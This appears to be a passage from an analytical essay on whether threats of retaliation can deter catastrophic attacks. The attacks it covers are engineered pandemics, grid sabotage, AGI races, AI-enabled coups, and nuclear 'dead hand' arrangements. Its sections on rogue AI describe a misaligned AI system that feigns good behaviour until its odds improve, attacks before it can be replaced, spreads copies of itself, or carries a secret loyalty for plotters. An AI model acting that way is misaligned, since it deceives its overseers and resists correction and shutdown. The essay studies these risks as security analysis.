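Under the invented payoffs used earlier (20 for success and 100 for punishment), an attacker who is certain of success holds back only if the chance of punishment is above 20%. For that, the average time investigators take to identify the attacker (A) must be less than four times the average time the retaliator survives (R). If the retaliator survives six months on average, investigators must identify the attacker in less than two years on average. If they take as long as the anthrax inquiry, which lasted a little over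 eight years, the chance of punishment falls to about 6%.

This is generous to the retaliator because it assumes that investigators always succeed and that the government then acts. It may also be too harsh, because the anthrax inquiry was a criminal case about a lone insider, and a government facing millions of deaths would assign far more people to the investigation. The attacker is relying on staying anonymous until the states hunting it collapse, but a well-staffed investigation might identify it within two years. Premise 2 is therefore plausible but far from certain in a Wildfire pandemic.

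### A slow pandemic

Biberman argues in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that a genetically engineered weapon undermines the threat to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, because a biological attack, unlike a nuclear explosion, may happen without any visible sign. In the extreme case, a Stealth pandemic, the victims absorb the first strike without knowing they have been attacked.

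Submarines give little protection against a disease that causes no symptoms for years. Two weeks of isolation before a patrol catches only diseases that cause symptoms within two weeks, and most crews pass through port over several months, so sailors would be infected like everyone else. They would still feel well, as would presidents, generals and detectives. For years after the release, the retaliator would be intact and able to respond, but it would not know there had been an attack.

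The outcome depends on when someone notices the virus. Gopal and colleagues think nobody would today, because doctors rarely sequence viruses from patients who seem to have a cold. If a monitoring system did detect the virus early, they think experts would very probably see at once that someone had engineered it to do harm. That would avoid a dispute like the one over the origin of Covid-19. Investigators would then have years to find the attacker while police forces and laboratories still functioned. If the states investigating could expect to survive another three years, even an investigation as slow as the anthrax inquiry would have about a 27% chance of naming the attacker in time, which is enough to deter in the example above.

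Such a government could punish a small group by arresting its members, so it wouldn't need nuclear weapons. If the culprit were another state, the decision would be harder. Gopal and colleagues doubt that politicians would order costly health measures before anyone had been hospitalized or died. Starting a nuclear war over deaths that scientists had only predicted would take much more nerve, at least until some of the predictions came true.

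Late discovery is worse for the retaliator. If the first sign is large numbers of people falling seriously ill, the release may have happened three years earlier. Witnesses have forgotten, and travel records or camera footage may be gone. With a year left on average, the same pace of investigation gives about an 11% chance of identifying the attacker in time. Here too the retaliator still has its missiles, and its leaders may be dying and furious, but it doesn't know who attacked.

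### Attacks on power, food and communications

Sabotage could stop essential services without any disease. The timeline would be quite different, mainly because a blackout doesn't spread between continents by infection. An attacker would have to reach each country's power stations or networks separately, which takes more people and preparation and leaves more evidence. Only a powerful state or a very capable AI system is likely to manage this worldwide. The AI case belongs with takeover, and a powerful state has territory that others can hit.

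Victims of an attack on power grids would know within minutes that something was wrong, and the failure of many grids at once would look deliberate. Military bases have generators and fuel, and submarines make their own electricity, so the forces could operate for weeks while civilian life broke down. Attribution might still be slow if the sabotage came through computer networks, but investigators would start on the first day.

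Communications are the more dangerous target because an attack on them is a direct attack on the chain of command. A force that can't receive orders may be useless even if it is undamaged. Governments have prepared for this, for example by placing sealed orders aboard submarines, and an attacker couldn't be sure of having cut every link.

Food shortages would take longer to develop, since countries hold stocks and harvests come at different times. An attack with a crop disease might look natural, and its origin could be hard to establish, as with Covid-19. Gopal and colleagues estimate that 3 billion people would die if the world lost the workers who make and distribute industrial fertilizer. About 5 billion people would survive, some of them in countries that feed themselves and have working armies. A state that attacked food or power supplies would therefore be less protected from punishment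 than one that started a pandemic.

### Who would be left

After a crippling attack, the attacker has to worry about retaliation from whoever copes best. Nine states have nuclear weapons, on three continents. If each had a 70% chance of collapsing and their fates were independent, the chance that all nine would collapse would be only 4%. Their fates would be linked, because the same disease would threaten all of them, and Gopal and colleagues consider every country unprepared. But differences in geography and competence would still give some states a better chance than others, and any one survivor might be enough to retaliate.

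That survivor would also have its own reasons to retaliate. Third parties may stay out of it when one country attacks another, but a global pandemic harms every state it reaches, so the survivor would be avenging its own dead. A government that took ten years to rebuild could keep samples, go through captured documents, and then punish an attacker who had long since stopped hiding. It's hard to say whether it would still care by then. Its people may have other priorities, such as growing food, and some of those responsible would have died in the pandemic themselves.

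Most attempts would probably do far less damage than even a crippling attack. Lewis and colleagues cite Al-Qaeda's failure to develop biological weapons and the ineffectual attempts of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, biosecurity experts expected two attacks by non-state groups to kill more than 1,000 people each by 2050. Their median forecast for attacks killing more than 100,000 was zero (Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

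Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used forecasts from the same tournament to estimate roughly how likely an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity is to cause extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left. The result is 3.9% using experts' forecasts and 0.2% using those of superforecasters, generalists with a good record on short-term questions. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100. Clancy raised this to 1.43% to exclude futures in which something else, such as AI, had already transformed or ended civilization. Spread over the years from 2037, when Clancy assumes that the danger increases, this is about 0.023% a year. Clancy put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity at 0.58%, and dividing 0.023% by 0.58% gives the experts'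 3.9%.

The experts' figure is sensitive to the method, while the superforecasters' barely changes. A rate of 0.58% a year would add up to about a 30% chance of such a pandemic by 2100, roughly twice what the experts predicted, so using it lowers the estimated odds that such a pandemic causes extinction. Dividing the experts' 1% chance of extinction by their 10.25% chance of a pandemic gives nearly 10%. Only seven biosecurity experts answered the final survey on extinction, and the organizers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

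Less extreme outcomes matter more for retaliation. Clancy's estimates imply that an engineered pandemic of this size has a 16% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity according to superforecasters, and 12% according to experts. Direct division gives 21% and 39%, respectively. On any of these figures, most such pandemics would leave at least 90% of people alive and nearly every government and nuclear force intact. In those cases Premise 2 is false, and whether the attacker escapes punishment depends on attribution.

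These forecasts predate several years of rapid progress in AI and biology, but newer ones mainly estimate how often epidemics might start. In a 2025 survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts, the median respondent put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology test (*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*). Restricting AI models and screening orders for synthetic genes would bring the risk back close to its original level, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In late 2025 the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a major outbreak among people, animals or plants before 2030.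 The tournament's numbers remain the better guide to how epidemics might end.

These figures are averages over every kind of engineered pandemic, including accidents and attacks with limited aims, so someone who was trying to kill everyone might have a better chance than 4%. But if such an attacker believed the 4% figure, then with the same payoffs as before, even a 1% chance of being caught after a failure would be enough to deter them. The calculation no longer holds if the attacker doesn't mind being punished, and a person who wants everyone dead may not plan to survive.

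## Takeover by a state, a small group or an AI system

A person or government that seizes permanent power over everyone else plans to be there afterwards. Retaliation therefore avoids two obstacles it would face after a pandemic, because the attacker is easy to identify (in the model, q is close to 1) and has an enormous amount to lose (C is huge). Billions of people may also be alive and eager to punish the new ruler. The threat of punishment then depends almost entirely on s, the chance that someone still has the means to strike.

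Once a takeover is complete, s is zero by definition. Before then, there is usually a period when others can see what is happening and can still seriously harm the attacker. How long this period lasts and who can act during it depend on whether the attacker is a state that has pulled ahead of its rivals, a small group that captures a state from inside, or an AI system acting for itself.

### A state that wins a race in AI

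Many people who worry about takeover by a state are thinking of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models such a race between two states and argues that the size of the possible disaster does not slow the race.

The state that deploys AGI first is the Leader and the other is the Follower. Deployment costs the Leader I. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and it produces a prize worth V. The Follower gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. With probability 1 − π the system is misaligned and causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. More time spent on safety research raises π. The expected payoffs are:

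Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

and D does not appear. For deployment to be worth more than nothing to the Leader, V has to exceed [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π], which is usually much higher. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in that range deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

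Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, π is one half and S is zero. A state will want to go first if the prize exceeds 20, even though deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 120. If the prize is 60, going first is worth −30 and coming second is worth −50, so the state goes first. Doubling D raises the threshold for a positive expected value to 220 but leaves the threshold for going first at 20.

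A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it estimates that it has a 50% chance of aligning its AI and its rival has a 40% chance, the lower threshold drops from 20 to zero, and a larger D would reduce the threshold further.

This result assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys. If both could rely on each other to wait, each would get a payoff of zero, which is better than −30. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the benefit of going first. Tan thinks that model describes states choosing whether to start a race, while his describes states already in one.

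### Is there really no second strike?

Tan compares the race with a nuclear stand-off, in which a state that holds back survives. A state with probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can be used attacks only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 120 with the same numbers. This threshold rises with D, because D is now the damage from the enemy's retaliation, which a state can avoid by not attacking. Tan argues that the AGI race has no credible second strike, because the Leader dominates the Follower in every domain if the Leader's system is aligned, and the Follower is ruined anyway if it is misaligned.

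Retaliation adds little to an accident that has already ruined both sides. But the model only assumes its claim about an aligned system. If the Follower's missile submarines still worked once the Leader had a working AGI, the Follower could threaten a punishment that only the Leader would suffer, and this would not cancel. With S at zero, the Leader's threshold becomes I/π + sR, where R is the damage and s is the chance that the Follower can and does inflict it. If R is 200 and s is one half, the threshold rises from 20 to 120, and a prize of 60 is no longer enough.

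The Follower's threat might not be credible. Few governments would start a nuclear war because a rival had deployed AGI. A threat to retaliate against an attempt to disarm or occupy the country would be much more credible. Surviving nuclear forces would therefore do more to stop a state from using AGI to conquer others than to stop it from deploying AGI. In Tan's terms, the Follower would keep some of what it values, so S would be above zero. An S of one quarter doubles the lower threshold to 40.

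Tan also proposes a penalty that only the Leader pays. The Leader would deposit capital with an independent custodian before deploying, and would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. The penalty has to come before the catastrophe because there may be nobody to collect it afterwards. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the Leader take account of the harm to both states. Tan concedes that no state could post that much, though a smaller sum would still help. The scheme also needs a regulator that superpowers obey, and none exists.

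### Can AI take away nuclear retaliation?

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to stop a nuclear rival from retaliating: destroy all its weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable enough to risk an attack. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

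Pimpale's argument is mainly about money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment is engineering, testing and paperwork, which AI could do. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defender would have the advantage. The leading state could then afford satellites, drones and interceptors in numbers that have always been too expensive.

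Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI might detect a submarine by combining faint traces from thousands of sensors. Pimpale suggests that radar satellites could spot surface wakes, laser satellites could detect submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow whatever the satellites find.

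Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, is much less worried and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Of the technologies Sanchez examined, which included quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that states can use the same sensors and drones to protect their submarines.

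Asia Times reports a forecast by the British electronics researcher David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent sooner, in the mid-2030s. It also reports doubts from Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. Chinese articles claim that a detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, but Black and Kaushal note that this would take many layers of connected sensors.

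Pimpale and Sanchez disagree partly about physics. Cheap satellites are no use if satellites can't detect submarines, and Sanchez's survey is the stronger evidence on that point. But a forecast covering decades also requires an assumption about the speed of research, which AI may change.

An attacker would need to find nearly every submarine at once. Suppose that ten are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each. If their fates are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. With the payoffs used earlier, a 40% chance of retaliation is twice what is needed to deter. To escape deterrence, the attacker would need about a 98% chance of sinking each submarine. The submarines' fates may not be independent, however, since a sensor that finds one will probably find others like it.

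Missiles on trucks, which Russia and China use, look more vulnerable. AI is well suited to searching huge numbers of satellite images for a known kind of vehicle, and this could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to bomb. Lalwani replies that the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, move the trucks at night and, in a war, shoot down satellites, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

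It is harder to judge whether an attacker could disable command systems. Some bunkers are 700 meters underground, and a direct hit might not destroy them. A cyberattack might disable a command system without destroying its bunker, and Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely, but that AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to delay or confuse them. A delay of minutes could help the attacker, because a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes. But an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking war, and some states have arranged to retaliate even if their command system no longer works.

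Missile defense has to stop the remaining missiles. An intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and can release decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions plans to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale suggests keeping tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit. Even if these interceptors worked perfectly, a state could deliver a weapon by underwater drone or smuggle it in beforehand.

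Strategists disagree about how much retaliation has to get through to deter an attack. Many academics hold that a few warheads on cities are enough, so destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal achieves little. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The second view is more dangerous when an attacker hopes to rule the world or fears that a rival soon will, because the prize is larger than in any earlier war and waiting may look worse than attacking. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield warheads could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to launching one.

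The speed of change matters more than any single technology. A state that sees a rival building thousands of interceptors has years to respond, but it might see nothing if the rival became much better at analyzing data the rival already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that dangerous periods could follow if AI improves faster than states can adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, goes further and argues that a state without comparable AI will eventually lose its nuclear deterrent.

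Tan's claim therefore isn't true today. A state that deployed AGI tomorrow would still have to deal with all the submarines of several countries, and it couldn't find them. The claim could come true after a long period of very fast progress by one country. In the meantime, nuclear weapons protect states better against coercion than against economic and political domination. The United States and South Korea have about 1,000 times North Korea's wealth and still can't make it give up what it cares about most. But a country that led in AI could buy up industries, win over elites and make other countries dependent on its systems without doing anything that justified a nuclear response.

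In the RAND report *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for this uncertainty rather than rely on winning the race. They favor making the US AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A lagging state could also sabotage its rival's AI projects, but this would matter only while the gap between them is still small.

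### A small group that seizes a state

A coup ordinarily needs many people, and any of them can refuse, inform on the plotters or change sides. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could remove the need for so many people. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots sold to the government would obey someone else during a coup. The plotters could also keep the best systems for planning, weapons design and hacking to themselves. A handful of people, or even one person, might be enough to seize power, and the report considers established democracies vulnerable too.

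Who could punish those attempting a takeover depends on how they attempt it. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes: winning over the existing armed forces, building a private force, and using elected office to dismantle checks and balances.

If the group turns the armed forces against the government, the soldiers and officers who stay loyal are the obvious ones to retaliate. A human army usually has some, and Tullock's dictator had to fear his own officials even after he had won. A ruler whose soldiers, police and clerks are obedient machines doesn't face either threat. Strikes and mass resignations are also less effective if the economy can run without the people who stop working.

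A company's private robot force is easier to punish while it is growing, because robots need factories and the state still has an army that can seize those factories. But the government may come to rely on the same company for its own defense and discover the conflict of interest late.

An elected leader who removes checks on their power one at a time may never give anyone a clear moment to retaliate. Each step can be legal, or nearly so. Courts, legislators and voters can punish the early steps, when the harm still looks modest, but they have less power to punish each later one.

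Other states have the means to punish a group that seizes power, but they may have little reason to. A coup in one country isn't an attack on its neighbors, and governments have often come to terms with whoever controls the capital. If the country has nuclear weapons, the new rulers inherit them and can use the nation's second-strike force to deter a foreign army that might otherwise have removed them.

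Nuclear retaliation is also a poor way to deter a small group from seizing power. It would mostly kill the new rulers' subjects, who are themselves victims of the coup and whom the rulers may not care about. Sanctions would also mostly hurt the subjects. To deter the group, foreign governments would have to threaten its members personally, or threaten the data centers and weapons their power depends on.

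But if the group also tried to take over the rest of the world, other nuclear states would be defending themselves, and the group would face the same threat of retaliation from their submarines as any other would-be conqueror. This is the best reason to think that control of one country, even the most powerful, would not automatically lead to control of all of them, although other states' deterrents would do little to help the people of the country already taken.

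Within a country, the main deterrent to a takeover is the punishment plotters face if they fail, and AI weakens this too. Plotters who fear punishment will wait until success looks likely enough, but human conspirators can't wait indefinitely, because every month increases the risk that someone talks. Plotters who make military software secretly loyal to them run less of that risk, though an inspector may discover the loyalty. They can wait until the military depends on the software and then act when they are nearly certain to win.

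Whoever gives AI systems control of an army takes on a new risk. If the systems aren't loyal, they may keep the power for themselves.

### An AI system that acts for itself

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that people don't want it to pursue. Threats can influence such a system even if it has no feelings, as long as it anticipates what people will do and chooses its actions accordingly.

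*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, so they don't need to deter it. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity, so threats would not stop it. Threats might influence the wide range of moderate-power systems in between, which could either defeat people or lose to them.

Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment fails to deter even here, regardless of who survives. A company that discovers its AI system is misaligned will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the law allows this. The system expects this and would face the same result if it attacked and lost, so the threat of punishment does not deter it further. A prisoner already sentenced to death is in a similar position. In the model used earlier, C is zero, so any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

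They illustrate the problem with a small game. "Attack" here includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If people don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first is an advantage, and acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

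### What people could threaten

An AI system that can copy itself is harder to threaten than a person, because if one copy is shut down, another can continue pursuing the same goal. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies with identical goals as one actor if they can coordinate. That actor loses little when a single copy is shut down.

An AI system that has copied itself can still lose other things. It needs computers and electricity, and it may want money or influence. Above all, it would be less likely to achieve its goal if people destroyed every copy or changed what the copies were trying to do. Because the system has copies, a serious threat has to reach nearly all of them or the resources they share.

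*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examined whether people could counter an AI system that had already spread around the world. It considered three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

One option for stopping an AI system that is out of control is to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. By a rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, while the damage to power grids could cripple the human response. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. A second option is to shut down the internet, which would be very difficult because it has so many redundant connections, and would stop services that people need. The third option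 is to release another AI program to hunt the first, which is speculative and might create a second system out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that preventing the situation is most important. The study examined how to defeat a rogue AI and did not address deterrence, but its findings are relevant to it. A threat to wreck the world's electronics is hard to believe when people depend on them as much as the AI does. During the Cold War, people similarly doubted that the United States would risk New York to defend Hamburg, but here the retaliator would be doing the damage to itself.

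The government might also be unsure whom it was fighting. In *Infinite Potential*, RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A state could blame its own attack on a rogue system, and a rogue system could try to make its attack look like a state's.

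Threats are more likely to deter an AI before it has spread. While it runs in a few known data centers, people can shut it down easily, and a system that expects to be caught has a reason not to attack yet. But it may only be waiting, behaving well and letting people rely on it until its odds improve. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, it may attack now, even with a poor chance of success. The threat of shutdown can deter the system only if it believes it will be left running as long as it behaves.

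### Giving an AI system something to lose

American doctrine would call it "encouraging restraint" to give an adversary reason to expect a tolerable outcome if it holds back. In 1991, Saddam Hussein could expect to keep his country if he held back, but a misaligned AI system today has no similar expectation.

The simplest offer to an AI system is a promise not to delete it or alter its goals. Salib and Goldstein think this would be too fragile. In their example, people keep the AI working mainly for them, but the legal protection raises its payoff for obeying to 1,500, compared with 1,000 for rebelling. People get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide in this arrangement. That isn't enough, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need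 more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement.

The promise is also hard to believe, because people could break it later. A treaty in which both sides agreed not to destroy each other would be no easier to believe because, as Salib and Goldstein observe, nobody would be left to sue if either side broke it.

They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue over basic harms, much as corporations can. An AI might provide a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size. Each deal leaves both sides slightly better off, and both have a reason to keep the peace because an attack would end the prospect of many more deals.

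In the game above, a surprise attack gains the AI 2,000 more than peace does. If the AI discounts the future at 5% a year, a permanent income from trade of slightly more than 100 a year outweighs that gain. At 20%, the income has to be above 400. Trade can therefore make peace the best outcome for both sides, but it doesn't make either side trust the other. If the AI thinks people are about to attack, it still does better by attacking, since the trade would end anyway.

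A more basic objection is that the AI must want something people can supply. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may remain useful trading partners even after AI surpasses them at every task. A very capable system might find its own time so valuable that it would rather pay people to do the work where its advantage over them is smallest. This gives it a reason to trade with people as long as they control their own land, energy and computers. But to a system strong enough to take those things safely, everything humans own is likely to be worth more than their work.

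Property also makes an AI system more powerful. The system could use computing time it earned honestly to plan an attack, so trade may give it a better chance of winning a war as well as more to lose from one. Whether offering it property makes people safer depends on which of these grows faster. Lawmakers would have to judge this without being sure of the system's goals, and a misaligned system would have good reason to appear satisfied with the arrangement.

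Salib and Goldstein see these rights as a foundation for legal duties, because a court can usefully fine an AI system only if it owns property. They don't claim that the rights are sufficient. Giving the system assets it could lose addresses Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The threat of losing them could deter a system that is strong enough to be dangerous but still expects to lose some conflicts, though a court would have no more leverage than anyone else once the system stopped expecting to lose.

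## Retaliation arranged in advance

A government can decide in advance what should be done with its missiles if an attack destroys it. This is the main reply to premise 1, which says that punishment needs a working retaliator after the attack. Britain and Russia both have such arrangements. In 1960 an American strategist described a more extreme one, mainly to explain why nobody should build it.

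### The British letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes to the captains of the country's four missile submarines, with orders for what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who once oversaw policy on nuclear command at the Ministry of Defence, explains the reasoning in *United Kingdom*. Britain is small, so one very heavy attack could kill the prime minister and any deputies named to take over the decision. It could also wreck so much of the communications network that an order to fire might not get through. Because of the letters, an attacker cannot hope to escape retaliation this way.

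One British submarine is always on patrol. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, the prime minister's letter stays in a safe inside another safe, and the captain must complete a long series of checks before opening it. The current checks are secret. A Cabinet Office brief from June 1983 describes an older version, in which the captain first opened a letter from the fleet's commander. That letter allowed him to open the prime minister's after an obvious nuclear attack on Britain, or if all British naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours.

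The captain can fire without help from shore. British missiles have no locks that require a code from outside the submarine, and Gower infers that each submarine carries the information it needs to strike a wide range of possible enemies. In peacetime, though, the missiles have no targets loaded.

Nobody outside Downing Street knows what the letters contain. *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) repeats a 2016 Guardian report that the options include retaliating, sailing to Australia, joining the US "if it is still there", and using the captain's own judgment. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for documents about the options. The ministry had none, and it does not keep old letters once new ones replace them.

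Gower argues that this secrecy is enough, because an attacker can't rule out that the prime minister has ordered retaliation. But an attacker can still guess. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have decided not to retaliate (Arms Control Wonk, *Trident on the Radio*, 2008). Jeremy Corbyn said in 2015, as leader of the opposition, that he would never use nuclear weapons, while Theresa May told Parliament in 2016 that she would.

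With the invented payoffs used earlier, an attacker who is certain of success holds back if the chance of punishment is above 20%. Such an attacker would hold back even if it thought the prime minister was 75% likely to have forbidden retaliation, because that leaves a 25% chance of punishment. This assumes that the submarine survives and that the captain obeys and knows whom to strike.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

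The Soviet Union dealt with the same danger by building rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The system is called Perimeter, and in the West people often call it the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how it works from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
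2. Instruments at the station then check for two things: a break in communications with the General Staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If both occur, the station forms a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets take off and fly over the country's missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their own crews.

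The Soviets rehearsed a prearranged retaliation on November 13, 1984. They launched a communications rocket, which relayed a launch order from space to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The second missile took off 40 minutes after the first, and to American intelligence the rehearsal looked like an ordinary test of two missiles.

The rockets exist, but witnesses disagree about whether the system can launch them without a human decision. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed two of these witnesses for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch without anyone pushing a button. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said the system was normally off and would be activated only in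 a crisis. Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told the interviewers in 1993 that the chief of the armed forces had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that nobody had ever built it.

Blair's account falls in between, with a small team carrying out mechanical steps and machines doing the rest. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders had considered full automation but decided to leave the launch to duty officers in a bunker. His account is probably closest to the truth for the Soviet period, but the system may have changed since. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that one of Perimeter's developers now says the modernized system can go ahead without the final human decision once someone has switched it to the right mode.

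The modernization is well documented. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses Russian procurement records to show extensive building work at a command center under a mountain in the Urals. But Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, objects to the word "reactivated" because Russia never turned the system off. He sees no sign that the upgrade changes how it works, and considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of running a nuclear force.

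The Soviets kept Perimeter secret for years, which makes little sense for a deterrent. Valery Yarynich, who helped build it, called the secrecy "utter stupidity", according to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012). One explanation is that its builders had another purpose. Thompson (2009) argues in Wired that Perimeter was partly meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. Secrecy would not weaken that effect, because a leader with a few minutes to judge a warning could still switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning turned out to be true.

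The United States had a simpler arrangement. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took the idea to its limit by imagining a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could kill everyone on Earth. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device.

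Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. He granted that the machine might do well on most of these, but it failed badly on control. Any deterrent can fail, and if this one did, it would kill far too many people, including citizens of countries that had no part in the quarrel, and no one could reconsider. Kahn wrote that he had once worried that some colonel would try to order one, but that almost everyone he described it to rejected it.

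The three arrangements also differ in how they select their victims, which matters a great deal outside nuclear war.

| | What sets it off | Who makes the last decision | Whom it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British letters | Signs that an attack has destroyed the government | The captain, following the prime minister's orders | Whoever the captain has been told, or believes, was responsible |
| Perimeter | Activation in a crisis, then nuclear explosions and a loss of contact | By most accounts, a few duty officers | Targets chosen beforehand |
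| Kahn's machine | Five nuclear explosions | Nobody | Everyone |

### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

The first two arrangements rely on people, who may be unwilling to strike back once deterrence has failed. Retaliation at that point saves nobody and kills people in the attacking country, most of whom had no part in the decision to attack. After a civilization-ending attack, it might kill a large share of the people still alive.

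In "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a situation in which the only likely way to prevent a terrible and unjust attack is to intend to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very probably prevent the attack, so that nobody would be harmed. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. This contradicts the common view that intending to do wrong is itself wrong.

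A good and rational person who knows she will have no reason to retaliate can't simply decide to intend to. Kavka concluded that she might have to try to corrupt herself by becoming someone who would retaliate.

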